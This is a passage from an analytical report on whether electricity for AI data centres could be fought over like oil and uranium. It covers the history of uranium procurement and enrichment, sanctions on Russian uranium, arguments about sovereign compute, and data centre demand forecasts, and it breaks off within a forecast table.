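| A captor can use what it takes | Whether the source would survive an attack, and whether the captor could move the output | Mosul in 1918, where there were no wells to wreck | The Caucasus in 1942 |

Embargoes, blockades and conquest work under different conditions. An embargo works against a country that lacks its own supply, cannot find a substitute in time and cannot buy from another seller. A blockade requires control of the route, but it can succeed even where there are many sellers because it stops deliveries from all of them. Conquest makes sense only if the captor can use what it takes. Japan held captured oil fields but lost oil at sea while shipping it.

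States attacked foreign oilfields when they were already at war, or when their leaders, like Saddam Hussein, believed they would not survive if they waited. To judge the risk of conflict over another resource, one would therefore have to ask whether a country could still buy what it lacked and how long its leaders thought they could hold out.

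## Historical evidence: competition for uranium

In 1944 the United States and Britain tried to buy up the world's uranium to keep it from rivals. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb within five years anyway, and within about fifteen the supply of ore exceeded demand. Governments still withhold nuclear fuel from each other, but most of their leverage now comes from the plants that process the ore.

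### Cornering the ore

Uranium is not rare, but hardly anyone had looked for it before the Second World War. Mines sold it as a by-product of radium and as a colouring for glass and ceramics. The richest known deposit was Shinkolobwe in the Belgian Congo, where some ore contained as much as 65% uranium oxide. Most other deposits held well under 1%. According to Adamson (2017), in *The secret search for uranium in Cold War Morocco*, Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard were mainly concerned about ore for the United States when they warned President Roosevelt about nuclear fission in 1939. They feared that Germany would get most of the known supply.

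The United States and Britain created the Combined Development Trust in June 1944 to buy uranium and thorium, a metal that reactors can convert into bomb material. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, became its chairman. According to the Nuclear Museum's history, one of his aims was to deny ore to the Soviet Union, and money for the purchases passed through a personal bank account. Groves also had a secret team, code-named Murray Hill, survey the world's deposits.

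*The Belgian Minister for Foreign Affairs to the American Ambassador* (1944) sets out the terms Belgium agreed to that September. Belgium would deliver ore containing about 3.44 million pounds of uranium oxide, or roughly 1,300 tonnes of uranium. The Americans and British would have first refusal on all the Congo's uranium until the delivery contract ended and for ten years afterwards. In return, they would help the company get equipment to reopen the mine and let Belgium share in any commercial use of the ore for energy.

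Even the two buyers had to ration the ore between themselves. Minutes published by the US State Department record a decision to use the wartime supply for American weapons, and a British complaint that this left Britain without a reserve.

Groves reported on the survey in December 1945, in *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman* (1945). The Trust's countries controlled 97% of the world's uranium output at the time. He thought the Soviet Union could not use its own poor deposits "unless costs of production are completely disregarded". He also told his superiors that complete control of the world's uranium was impossible.

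Even a 97% share could leave rivals enough material for a bomb. Groves considered 100 tons of uranium and thorium the smallest practical stock for an atomic project, and the Congo contract alone was for about thirteen times that much. To keep others from building a bomb, the Trust would have had to control almost every deposit in the world.

The Soviet Union found its uranium ore in lands its armies had occupied. It took the output of the old mines at Jáchymov in Czechoslovakia under a secret agreement of November 1945, and a Soviet company, later called Wismut, opened mines across the border in Saxony. Groves had named neither Czechoslovakia nor Germany in his letter. Prisoners dug much of the Czech ore and the authorities conscripted workers in Saxony, so the Soviet government did largely disregard the cost. By 1990 Wismut had produced more than 200,000 tonnes of uranium, about 150 times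 the amount in the 1944 Congo contract.

A shortage of ore slowed the Soviet programme at first. Igor Kurchatov, its scientific director, estimated that about 100 tons of uranium oxide captured in Germany had saved a year. Still, the Soviet test in 1949 profoundly shocked the US and British governments, according to *How a rich uranium mine thrust the Congo into the centre*, an extract in The Conversation from a book on Shinkolobwe. Neither government had known the programme was so far along.

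### From shortage to glut

The Trust's policy was to get high-grade ore out of the ground quickly, and Groves hoped to exhaust the Congo deposits in ten years. The drawback was that supply declined. According to a 1953 US report in ICAAD's archive of nuclear documents, shipments from Shinkolobwe had fallen sharply since July 1952 because open-pit mining had ended and the ore was getting poorer. The Trust's successor received 3,173 short tons of concentrate from all sources in 1952, less than it had planned.

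From 1948 the US Atomic Energy Commission guaranteed prices for American uranium ore and paid bonuses for new discoveries, and prospectors with Geiger counters spread across the Colorado Plateau. Canadian companies found large deposits in Ontario, and South African mines began recovering uranium from gold ore. France and the United States secretly searched Morocco together. By 1959 the Commission had so much uranium that it declined its options to buy more Canadian ore, and many mines closed.

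The wartime survey measured only the uranium deposits that people had found when they had little reason to look for them. In 2025, American reactor operators got most of their uranium from Canada, Kazakhstan, Australia, Uzbekistan and Namibia, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *Uranium Marketing Annual Report* (2026). Groves's letter names none of these countries, although Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan were then part of the Soviet Union.

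Producers tried to raise prices themselves in the 1970s. US rules kept foreign uranium out of American reactors, which were the largest market. From 1972 to 1975, companies from Canada, Australia, South Africa and France, together with the British firm Rio Tinto-Zinc, secretly fixed prices and divided up orders. The price rose from about $6 a pound to about $40 by 1976. It is hard to say how much of that increase the cartel caused, because the oil embargo had also convinced many utilities that they would need more reactors. They later cancelled many of those reactors, and by the early 1990s uranium cost less than $10 a pound.

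High uranium prices again led to more mining after 2007. The price for immediate delivery passed $130 a pound that year, Kazakhstan greatly expanded its mines, and by late 2016 the price had fallen below $20. So far, high prices have always ended shortages, but a shortage may last for years because new mines can take a decade to open.

### Why enrichment matters more than ore

Natural uranium is only 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope (variety of the element) that sustains a chain reaction in most reactors. Most reactors need fuel with 3 to 5%. Enrichment raises the share, usually by spinning uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges. The industry measures the effort in separative work units (SWU), which the EIA defines as

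$$\text{SWU} = W\,V(x_w) + P\,V(x_p) - F\,V(x_f), \qquad V(x) = (1-2x)\ln\frac{1-x}{x}$$

Here *F*, *P* and *W* are the kilograms of feed, product and waste, and each *x* is the fraction of uranium-235 in that material. Making 1 kg of fuel that is 4.5% uranium-235, with waste that is 0.25% uranium-235, takes 9.2 kg of natural uranium and 6.9 SWU. At the average prices American reactor operators paid in 2025, the uranium would cost about $1,400 and the enrichment about $750.

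A plant with spare centrifuges can also make up for scarce ore by extracting more of its uranium-235. If the waste contains only 0.15% uranium-235, the same fuel takes 7.8 kg of natural uranium and 8.8 SWU, or about 16% less ore and 28% more enrichment work. A country with plenty of ore but no enrichment plant can't make up for what it lacks in this way, because most reactors can't use uranium until someone enriches it.

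Governments worry about these plants because they can also produce bomb material. By the formula, enriching uranium to 4.5% takes more than three-quarters of the work needed to reach 90%, a typical level for weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections of their nuclear material. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed on conditions for selling fuel and equipment, with special restraint on enrichment technology. Suppliers refuse some sales even when they have plenty to sell because they fear what the buyer would do with the technology, a kind of refusal that oil importers rarely faced.

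The United States dominated uranium enrichment for the non-communist world until the 1970s. It stopped taking new orders in 1974, which gave Europeans another reason to build their own plants. After the Cold War, it let its capacity shrink, partly because Russia was selling it cheap fuel made by diluting uranium from old warheads. By 2024, Russia had about 44% of the world's enrichment capacity, according to Reuters.

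### Two bans that kept the trade going

In May 2024, two years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the United States enacted the *Prohibiting Russian Uranium Imports Act* (2024). It bans imports of Russian low-enriched uranium, the kind used in reactors, but allows waivers until 1 January 2028. The law firm Orrick's *Prohibiting Russian Uranium Imports Act Unlocks $2.72 Billion for U.S. Uranium Market* (2024) explains that the act also released $2.72 billion for American production. The act's stated purpose was to reduce dependence on Russia, and it was not passed because of AI.

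Russia responded in November 2024 by banning exports of enriched uranium to the United States, though S&P Global reported that Russia's export regulator could still issue one-time licences. Global Trade Alert's *Russia* entry records that the ban was extended to 31 December 2027, the day before the American waivers end.

The American and Russian governments had both banned the trade in enriched uranium and wanted it to stop eventually, but neither was ready to give it up at once. In 2025 American reactor operators bought 3.28 million separative work units (SWU) of enrichment from Russia, 26% of their total. American plants supplied 23% and France 18%. Russia's share had been 17% a decade earlier, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in nuclear-news' *Kremlin Still Key for US Atomic Power Despite Looming Import Ban* (2026). The average price of enrichment rose 11%, to $108.70 per SWU.

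The deadline may be harder to meet than the law assumes. Langford, in the trade magazine *Skillings*, expects replacement enrichment plants to be ready only after 2028, and points out that more mining alone will not fill the gap. Europe also still buys enriched uranium from Russia. Kalinina (2026), in *ЕС нарастил импорт обогащенного урана из РФ почти в 8 раз*, reported that these EU imports rose nearly eightfold in early 2026, with France the largest buyer. Deliveries of nuclear fuel are irregular, so a few months' figures can exaggerate a trend.

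Buyers can, however, reduce their dependence on one country's fuel processing if they are willing to pay for a second supplier and wait for it to qualify its product. Several EU countries run Russian-designed reactors that long depended on Russian fuel assemblies. By the end of 2025, all the operators of these reactors had contracts with other suppliers, according to World Nuclear News' *US, EU bodies report on nuclear fuel market situation*.

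Some new reactor designs need fuel enriched to between 5 and 20%, known as high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU). Russia was long the only commercial supplier. In December 2022 the American company TerraPower delayed its first reactor by at least two years because it could not get the fuel elsewhere. Congress set aside $700 million of the 2024 money for HALEU, but the fuel is still a bottleneck, according to *What Happens to 40% of the World's Uranium If Russia Turns Off One Chemical?* (Sterling, 2026). By the formula above, 1 kg at 19.75% takes about 41 SWU, six times as much as 1 kg of ordinary fuel, so a HALEU programme would compete with existing reactors for enrichment until new enrichment plants open.

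### Mines in dispute

Sterling's title refers to sulphuric acid, which Kazakhstan uses to dissolve uranium underground. Kazakhstan mines about 40% of the world's uranium. In September 2026, Russia began requiring an extra approval for its acid exports until the end of the year, but did not ban them. Sterling writes for an investor site that has a paid relationship with a uranium company, so he has some reason to stress the danger, but Kazakhstan does depend on the acid.

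Niger has gone further and taken over foreign mines. The military government that seized power in July 2023 revoked the permits of Orano, the French state-controlled nuclear company, and nationalised the Somaïr mining company in June 2025. In August 2026 it gave the Arlit uranium mining permit to a new state firm, according to World Nuclear News' *Niger awards Arlit uranium mining permit to state-owned company* (2026).

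Niger owns the uranium but has struggled to sell it. The country had exported none since the nationalisation, and more than 1,800 tonnes of concentrate, worth about $380 million, were stuck there, according to *Uranium du Niger* (Hessoun, 2026). Orano's legal claims discourage buyers. A Romanian company reportedly sought a third of the stock at Niamey airport (Noude, 2026, *Uranium du Niger*). On 1 October the mines minister met Uranium One, a Russian state company (Amoussou, 2026, *Uranium*). The stranded concentrate is roughly 2% of a year's world demand, so France's loss of a supplier had little effect on world supply.

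China has mostly obtained uranium by buying it. Its state companies control the Husab and Rössing mines in Namibia, hold shares in Kazakh mines and sign long-term contracts. Britain did something similar for oil when it bought a stake in the Anglo-Persian Oil Company. In 2023, China and the United States were the two largest importers of Russian uranium, according to Reuters. Purchases like these can raise prices for other buyers, but they have not run out of uranium.

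### How much of the demand comes from AI?

Uranium for immediate delivery cost $75.80 a pound at the end of November 2025, according to Nuclear News' *Uranium prices near lowest level in more than two months* (2025). By mid-November 2026 the price had risen 19% to $90.25, according to Lenta.ru's *Цены на важнейший для ядерной энергетики металл выросли* (2026). The price in new long-term contracts reached $96.50 in August, Crux Investor (2026) reported. That was above the 2007–08 peak of $95, although that peak would be roughly $150 in today's money.

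AI affects uranium prices. Uranium futures fell to about $67 in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model and investors began to doubt that AI would need so much power. They were back above $71 within four days, according to Nuclear News' *Uranium prices rise to highest level in more than two months* (2026). Nuclear deals by Google and Amazon strengthened expectations of demand in October 2026, according to FocusEconomics' *Uranium Prices* page. But Shine (2026) argues that the market does not appear to be in immediate shortage, because utilities are paying extra for deliveries later in the decade while near-term buying remains restrained.

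The physical effect has been much smaller so far. A nuclear plant normally runs near full power whoever buys its electricity, so a data centre's contract with a working reactor does not make the reactor use more uranium. AI adds to uranium demand only if it leads companies to keep a plant open longer, restart a closed one or build a new one. Google's 22-year contract for up to half the output of Loviisa, in Finland, supports an extension of the plant's life to 2050. Microsoft and Google have also agreed to buy power from closed reactors in Pennsylvania and Iowa that the owners plan to restart.

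New reactors could matter more. According to the IEA, agreements between data centre operators and projects for small modular reactors, which manufacturers plan to build largely in factories, rose from 25 GW to 45 GW during 2025. The first of these reactors will start only around 2030, and developers may never build some of them. Converting this capacity to tonnes of uranium allows a comparison with other demand. Dividing the 2026 demand estimate of 74,000 tonnes that Lenta.ru cites by the roughly 400 GW of nuclear capacity now operating gives about 185 tonnes per gigawatt a year.

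| Source of demand | Capacity | Natural uranium a year | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reactors worldwide | About 400 GW | 74,000 tonnes | Operating |
| Chinese reactors under construction | More than 30 GW | At least 5,500 tonnes | Being built |
| Small-reactor agreements with data centres | 45 GW | About 8,300 tonnes | First operation around 2030 |
| Restarts for Microsoft and Google | About 1.4 GW | About 260 tonnes | Planned or in progress |

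The restarts would add less than 0.4% to world demand. The small reactors would add about 11% if developers built every one, and perhaps more, since small reactors often use fuel less efficiently. China's reactors will need uranium sooner, and a reactor's first load of fuel is several times larger than its annual refuelling. China approved at least ten reactors each year from 2022 to 2025, under a programme that began long before the AI boom. For now, existing reactors and China's construction account for far more of the demand for uranium than AI does, though AI may account for a larger share of the recent rise in price.

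American figures show no shortage yet either. Reactor operators bought 16% less uranium in 2025 than in 2024, while total US commercial stocks grew 9%, to 170 million pounds. That is about four times what American reactors loaded that year. By comparison, IEA members must hold oil stocks equal to 90 days of net imports. Uranium takes up so little space that a country can store years of supply.

But much of such a stockpile may still need enrichment, and storing natural uranium does not add enrichment capacity. This problem is hard to foresee from the history of oil, in which states that feared running out looked for more territory or safer routes. Governments also feared running out of uranium ore, but it became abundant once they paid people to look for it. Enrichment capacity is slower to expand because plants are expensive, few companies have the technology, and governments restrict its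 spread. A country can therefore have plenty of uranium, in the ground or in storage, and still depend on a rival to enrich it.

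## Theory: whether electricity can be fought over like oil

Some countries have oil or uranium in the ground and others don't, but any country can build a power station. Anyone who expects a race for electricity has to explain why countries that can all make more of it would still compete over it. The usual explanation has four steps:

1. AI compute gives a country economic and military power.
2. A country needs to host that compute on its own soil, because renting it from abroad is not enough.
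3. Electricity limits how much compute a country can host.
4. Governments will therefore try to get more electricity than their rivals.

Van de Graaf (2025) comes closest to stating the whole argument in *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race*, where he writes that supplies of electricity and chips will determine how fast AI develops and which countries and companies control it. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) make the most developed case for hosting in *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment report, arguing that the countries that host compute will shape who controls AI and how people use it. In *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an essay for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Erich Grunewald compares oil with computing power but makes no such claim about electricity.

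Even if the first three steps are true, the fourth does not follow from them. They give each government a reason to want more electricity, which in Lewis Fry Richardson's arms-race model is home demand, the constant *g*. A reaction to a rival, *k*, requires the further premise that a country's gains from AI depend on being ahead. A hospital that uses AI to read scans gets the same benefit however many chips another country has, but an air force's benefit from AI depends on how many its rivals have. Phillips-Robins and colleagues supply this premise when they say that democracies need a shift in relative progress, and that a faster build-out everywhere would not help. The argument for a race is thus much stronger for military uses of AI than for most commercial ones.

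### Does more compute mean more power?

Grunewald finds four similarities between compute and oil. Compute is valuable to economies and armies, a few countries and companies hold most of it, governments can restrict it, and demand exceeds supply. To show its value, he cites a report that OpenAI spends nearly ten times as much on compute as on salaries. This spending is evidence of what companies expect to earn. One reader of Wildeford's newsletter asked where the productivity gains were, and called the reasoning circular because high valuations justify the spending on compute, which makes compute look strategic, which justifies the valuations.

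On the military side, Russell and McGravey (2025), in *Digital oil*, treat access to chips as critical to American security, and Amoah, Bazilian and colleagues (2025), in *Data Centers at Risk*, warn that slower compute would degrade the US military's command and control. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, describe a case from September 2025, when the American AI developer Anthropic found that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Anthropic's coding agent to try to spy on about thirty organisations. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, though only a few of the intrusions succeeded.

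So AI can already add to a state's power. But the spies used an American company's model, and China did not have to host anything. They also didn't need much compute. In British government tests that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, a full attempt to break into a simulated company network cost about £65 by early 2026. A country's total compute probably matters more for training the strongest models or running millions of copies at once.

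More efficient AI might also reduce the need for electricity. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, matched the performance of OpenAI's GPT-4 at roughly a tenth of the training cost. The usual reply is the Jevons paradox, in which a cheaper resource finds so many new uses that people consume more of it in total. Whether that happens depends on how strongly demand responds to price. Let *e* be the electricity needed for one unit of AI work, and suppose the price of that work falls in step with *e*. If each 1% fall in price raises use by about ε%, total electricity use *E* follows

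$$E \propto e^{\,1-\varepsilon}$$

When *e* halves, electricity use falls by 29% if ε is 0.5 and rises by 41% if ε is 1.5. The paradox occurs only when ε is above 1. Grunewald's evidence suggests that AI has been in that range. For ten years, algorithms and chips have become more efficient, and companies have used the savings to train larger models and serve more users. He also disputes the claim that scarcity helps by forcing engineers to be clever. If it did, he says, countries would put tariffs on AI chips and companies would sell theirs.

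The next decade may not resemble the last. Another reader recalled that much of the optical fibre companies laid in the late 1990s went unused because engineers found ways to send far more data through each strand. The same could happen to data centres. A government that had built power plants for them would lose less than the fibre companies did, since factories and electric cars could use the electricity instead.

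### Is renting compute abroad enough?

For most of the twentieth century governments bought their oil from other countries, and they might be able to rent compute from abroad in the same way. Data is cheap to send over long distances, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues concede that the delay between a distant user and a data centre is not yet significant for most uses of AI.

Cruzes (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, rates AI work by how easily it can be moved. He gives training low portability because thousands of chips must work in step, answering users' requests medium portability, and large analyses that can wait high portability. A training run therefore has to stay in one well-powered place, but that place can be abroad, and the trained model is a file that its owner can copy anywhere.

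The better argument for hosting is the danger of being cut off. Leicht points out in *Datacenter Delusions* that a country can fill a petroleum reserve or a gas store, but it cannot stockpile AI output. Oil stocks can cover a partial cut-off for more than a year, but a country that rents all its compute would feel the loss the same day.

Something close to this happened in June 2026, when the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to get licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off worldwide. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, firms and public bodies in allied countries got no notice.

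But those countries lost access to the models. A country with its own data centres would have lost it too, and its chips would have sat idle. Hosting data centres protects a country only if it also has models it can run without the developer's consent, such as open-weight models, whose developers publish the files. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller countries aim for control over running models and leave training the most advanced ones to others.

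Hosting a data centre does not determine who controls its machines, either. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) collected data on 775 data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, which accounted for 48% of the total investment value. Among projects with reported AI uses, their share of the value was 56%. A state can claim authority over its own companies abroad as well as over whatever is on its territory, so the United States has legal power over much of this compute. The percentages are rough, because more than half of the projects had no identifiable operator and investment is only a proxy for computing power. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) likewise warns that judging control by the location of data can overstate how much control a country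 has.

Hosting data centers gives a government leverage and time. It can more easily tax and inspect a company that has sunk capital into a local site than a distant supplier. If it controls the site and has models to run, a ban on new chips hurts it slowly, because the old ones keep working for years. Leicht considers this a marginal gain in independence, since the country must still import new chips and models. The gain is most valuable for work that a state can't risk losing or exposing, such as classified analysis or software that runs a power grid, and that work may need only a modest amount of compute.

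Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest that countries hosting AI compute could gain influence similar to that of OPEC's members. They think a host with even a single-digit percentage of the world's compute could do real harm if it could credibly threaten to switch it off. Leicht examined this idea in 2025, after the United States and the United Arab Emirates agreed on a large sale of AI chips. He counted a country with 5% of the world's oil supply as a major oil power, and thought the Emirates might reach 5 to 10% of the world's compute if everything went well. All the European Union's planned large sites and France's would together provide perhaps 2%.

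Unlike an oil state, which can keep pumping without a foreign government's permission, an "AI oil state" has to keep buying chips from the United States or, one day, China. It would lose its supplier if it used its leverage. Leicht concludes that such a state's lasting advantage would be its ability to take delivery of chips and get them running when other countries lack the sites and power.

### Chips or power?

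A country can run no more chips than it has, and no more than it can power:

$$\text{chips running} = \min\left(\text{chips available},\ \frac{\text{power available}}{\text{power per chip}}\right)$$

In December 2025, OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, was using a little over 200 MW to run an estimated 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips, or about 2 kW per chip. At that rate, a country with a million such chips needs 2 GW. If it has 10 GW to spare, the other 8 GW adds nothing to its compute.

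China is in roughly that position. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, it generated nearly two and a half times as much electricity as the United States in 2024. Yet in 2025 it hosted only 14% of the world's advanced AI computing clusters, compared with about three-quarters in the United States. They estimate that China made 1 to 4% as many AI chips as the United States did that year, and say it has more than enough power to run every chip it can plausibly produce. Some American companies have the opposite problem. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said his biggest issue was power, not a glut of compute. Van de Graaf ranks electricity first and chips second, which may fit the United States but does not fit China.

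China's surplus electricity could still worry Washington, because power stations and transmission lines take years to build, while chips can be flown in. If the United States relaxed its export controls, or Chinese chip factories improved, China could put the new chips to work almost at once. But it needs those chips to turn its spare power into computing capacity, so denying it chips is more effective than denying it electricity.

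Within a country, limits on electricity supply are usually local. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) argues that forecasts of AI demand do not establish a global shortage of electricity, because capacity has to be available at the right place and time. In London, some housing developers learned that they might wait until 2037 for a grid connection. A data centre competes for power mostly with nearby users of the same grid, and this competition need not involve a foreign government.

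Some governments have responded to this strain by turning data centres away. Singapore stopped approving them in 2019 and now allows them only under strict efficiency rules. In 2022, Dublin's grid operator froze new projects that could not generate their own power. Both decisions came before the full scale of the AI boom was clear, so they are weak evidence of what governments would do now. They do show that a government can decide that hosting data centres is not worth the electricity.

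### Can allies share?

If countries can pool their compute, none of them needs more electricity than every rival. Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose that democracies do this through a loose network of partners without a formal organisation. They think the United States cannot build everything at home because its grid is strained, voters increasingly oppose data centres, and many foreign customers need or are legally required to use local ones. They also don't want the United States to rely on the Gulf states, which are in a volatile region, have close ties to China, and produced about 800 TWh of electricity in 2023, compared with 4,300 TWh in the United States.

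Together, the United States, its main allies and India generate nearly three times as much electricity as the United States alone, which puts them ahead of China. In a partnership, Canada could offer hydroelectric power, northern Europe wind and a cool climate, and Australia sunshine. Allies also control supplies that the United States lacks, such as the Dutch and Japanese machines that make advanced chips. The partners would approve each other's data centres faster, invest jointly in scarce minerals, and share safety research and incident reports. *AI Geoeconomics* (Collins and Bronk, 2025) also treats allied electricity and secure data centres as a single problem.

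Allies can't pool the electricity itself, since a Norwegian dam cannot supply a data centre in Texas. The United States would instead use compute in Norway, which is renting from abroad, and the Carnegie report says that leaves a country exposed. The report's answer is that these hosts are dependable and that each side needs the other. However, the licensing order of June 2026 gives the allies a reason to doubt that the United States would keep its side of the arrangement, and the Carnegie researchers themselves call worries about US reliability understandable.

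A coalition would also change the race without ending it. Its members would have less reason to compete with each other for electricity, but its stated aim is to keep democracies ahead of authoritarian states. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that a clear lead would make AI safer by reducing the pressure to cut corners. But Chinese planners could just as easily see that lead as a reason to build faster, much as one country can alarm another by sending its navy to protect its tankers.

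### Oil, uranium and electricity compared

How the competition would proceed depends on what one country can take from another or withhold from it.

| | Oil | Uranium | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found or made | Found | Found, then enriched in a plant | Made |
| Storable | For months, in tanks | For years, in little space | Mostly for hours, in batteries; longer as fuel or water behind a dam |
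| Shippable | Worldwide, by tanker | Worldwide, in small cargoes | By cable, mostly to neighbours |
| Concentrated | Large fields in a few regions | Ore in many countries, enrichment in few | Most countries make most of their own, but few make all the equipment |
| Replaceable | Slowly, in ships, aircraft and vehicles | Ore from other mines; enrichment slowly | Data centres must have it, but many sources can produce it |
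| Military use | Moves fleets and armies | Bombs and naval reactors | Runs bases, factories and data centres |
| How fast supply can grow | At once from spare wells; years for a new field | Up to ten years for a mine | One to two years for on-site generation in the United States; over ten for some power lines |

Whether an energy source is worth conquering depends mainly on whether it can be shipped. An army that captures an oilfield intact can sell the oil anywhere a tanker can go, but a captured power station can supply only the places its lines reach. Russia seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, the largest in Europe, in March 2022, and by that September none of its six reactors was supplying the grid. A state that seized foreign power stations to run AI would have to build lines back to its own territory or install its chips in a war zone. It could almost certainly get power sooner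 by building power stations at home.

Destroying a power station is much easier than profiting from it, because the attacker doesn't need power lines, fuel or a workforce willing to run the plant. Russian missiles and drones have damaged much of Ukraine's grid since 2022, though that war has nothing to do with computing. Theory therefore gives little reason to expect states to capture electricity supplies, but it does not rule out attacks on them.

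Where one country depends on another's electricity, a cut-off would hurt both sides quickly, because electricity is hard to store in large amounts. A seller that withholds oil can sell it later, but one that withholds solar power loses both the power and the income. The buyer is also more exposed than an oil importer, because it has no large stock to draw on while it looks for another supplier.

Electricity is also exposed to some of the risks of the fuel used to make it. A data centre that runs on imported gas depends on a pipeline or tanker that an enemy may be able to stop. Wind, sunlight and domestic coal don't have that weakness. Japan could make all its electricity at home and still be vulnerable to a blockade if its power stations ran on imported gas.

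Militaries need electricity less urgently than oil. Britain's fleet would have stopped without fuel in 1917. The US military used more than 85 million barrels of fuel in 2017, much of it to power ships, aircraft and combat vehicles, according to *A New World*, a 2019 report from the International Renewable Energy Agency. A modern military short of electricity for data centres could still send out its ships, though its intelligence and planning would be weaker.

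Proponents of a race can best reply by pointing to the speed of growth. A country can end an electricity shortage by building enough, but building can take years, and AI may advance a great deal in that time. If a country expects AI leadership to be settled by 2030, the date in OpenAI's letter, the prospect of plentiful power by 2036 will not reassure it. A temporary shortage is enough to cause competition if leaders believe they have only a limited time to secure the lead in AI.

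### No single point to capture

*If Compute is the New Oil*, by Mona Yacoubian and Sam Zabin of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, identifies a limit to the comparison between oil and compute itself. Compute has no single geographic point that a state could capture, because it depends on several chokepoints, including chips, software, energy and data centres. A 1973-style embargo would therefore be harder to impose. Disruptions could occur in more places, but their effect would be far more limited.

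Grunewald says that the production of advanced chips is more concentrated than oil production ever was. This doesn't contradict them, because concentration helps a state deny compute to others more than it helps a state seize it. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML supplies. The Netherlands can stop chipmaking elsewhere by refusing to export these machines. A country that captured a chip factory would still need ASML's parts, as well as software, a data centre and power.

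Electricity gives its owner less control over AI than oil gave its owner over a navy, because a country with abundant power still needs chips and other inputs, and it can fail for lack of any one of them. CSIS describes the Gulf states and the United States, for example, as mutually dependent, since American companies want Gulf energy and capital and the Gulf states need American chips.

### Does renewable energy make conflict less likely?

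Before the AI boom, some energy scholars studied whether countries would fight over electricity as it replaced oil. Overland (2019), in *The geopolitics of renewable energy*, complained that many writers simply applied the logic of oil and gas to electricity. He doubted that cutting off supply would make a good weapon, because most importers of electricity can develop their own wind and solar power, and an exporter's threats would push them to do so. He cites a study of 38 energy sanctions between 1938 and 2017, which excluded electricity because there were so few cases.

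That may be partly because countries have traded so little electricity that they have had few opportunities to withhold it. IRENA's more structural explanation is that oil and gas flow one way, from exporter to importer, while electricity often flows both ways between neighbours as solar output in one and wind output in the other rise and fall. Each side then has something to lose from a cut-off. Scholten, in *The Power of Energy*, likewise expects more equal relations as the distinction between exporters and importers blurs.

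IRENA also distinguishes stocks from flows. Oil is a stock, which people can store but use only once. Sunlight and wind are flows, which do not run out and are harder to disrupt. Nearly every country has some sunlight or wind, so controlling a strait or sea lane matters less. Vakulchuk, Overland and Scholten (2020), in *Renewable energy and geopolitics*, reviewed the wider literature and found broad agreement that renewable energy is better for peace than fossil fuels, but also concerns about critical materials and cyberattacks.

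These sources are less independent than they look. Overland and Scholten were both on the research panel for the commission behind IRENA's report, according to *The Geopolitics of Renewables* by Scholten, Bazilian and colleagues. Van de Graaf has also written reports on the subject for IRENA, which exists to promote renewable energy. He now describes a resource race, but his concerns about chips and minerals are compatible with the earlier work, which never claimed that competition would end.

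Overland expected competition over energy to shift from places to technology and patents. He compared this to the contest between Huawei, Samsung and Apple in mobile phones, which hurt some people, such as former Nokia workers in Finland, without leading to war. IRENA saw a risk that a few countries and companies would dominate clean energy technology and everyone else would depend on them. This resembles the uranium trade, where ore became plentiful and leverage came from enrichment.

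The argument for peace applies to AI only in part. Data centres need steady power day and night, and many American ones rely on natural gas, so the advantages of sun and wind do not automatically apply to them. The scholars were also mostly thinking about trade between countries over decades, and did not consider what happens when several governments want a lot of new capacity at once. Their reasoning is strong evidence that countries will not try to seize or embargo electricity itself, but weak evidence about whether they will rush to buy equipment.

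### What to expect if the theory is right

Competition should be most visible in speed. Because the shortage is of capacity in the right place, whoever connects chips first wins. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a year's delay costs an American data centre more than a doubling of its electricity price would. Governments that feel they are racing should therefore speed up permits and grid connections before they subsidise power.

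Countries will probably also compete for equipment, because turbines and transformers, unlike electricity, can be shipped to any buyer. Equipment is also what countries are most likely to fight over and try to keep from rivals. This rivalry will probably weaken as manufacturers expand, unless a government restricts the technology, as governments did with uranium enrichment.

The third likely form of competition is deals over sites. Countries with power to spare will offer it to companies and governments with chips, as the Emirates are doing in a joint data centre venture with France worth more than $30 billion. The bargaining may be hard, and the great powers may try to keep each other out, but it should look more like the last century's oil concessions and commercial agreements than its wars.

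The theory predicts that states will not invade each other for power stations. It also predicts that they will rarely use electricity cut-offs against countries that can build their own supply, though countries that import their fuel will remain exposed to blockades. An army may well attack data centres and the plants that power them during a war that began for other reasons. The theory would be in doubt if a state seized foreign generating capacity to run its own AI, or if equipment stayed scarce for many years without any government restricting it.

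## Forecasts and cost models

Electricity could hold back AI if a country cannot generate enough for all the data centres companies want, or if it cannot get power to new sites in time. Demand forecasts help show whether generation will fall short. Models of data centre costs show how much a company loses by waiting for power, and so how hard it should compete for sites that are ready sooner.

### How much electricity data centres will use

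The main reference for data centre demand is the IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, a 2026 report by the agency that oil importers founded after the 1973 embargo. In its central projection, called the Base Case, data centres use about 950 TWh in 2030, up from 485 TWh in 2025. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* gives the IEA's totals for all electricity, which allow a comparison:

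| | 2025 | 2030 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-focused data centres | Under 155 TWh | 465 TWh | Over 310 TWh |
| All data centres | 485 TWh | 950 TWh | 465 TWh |
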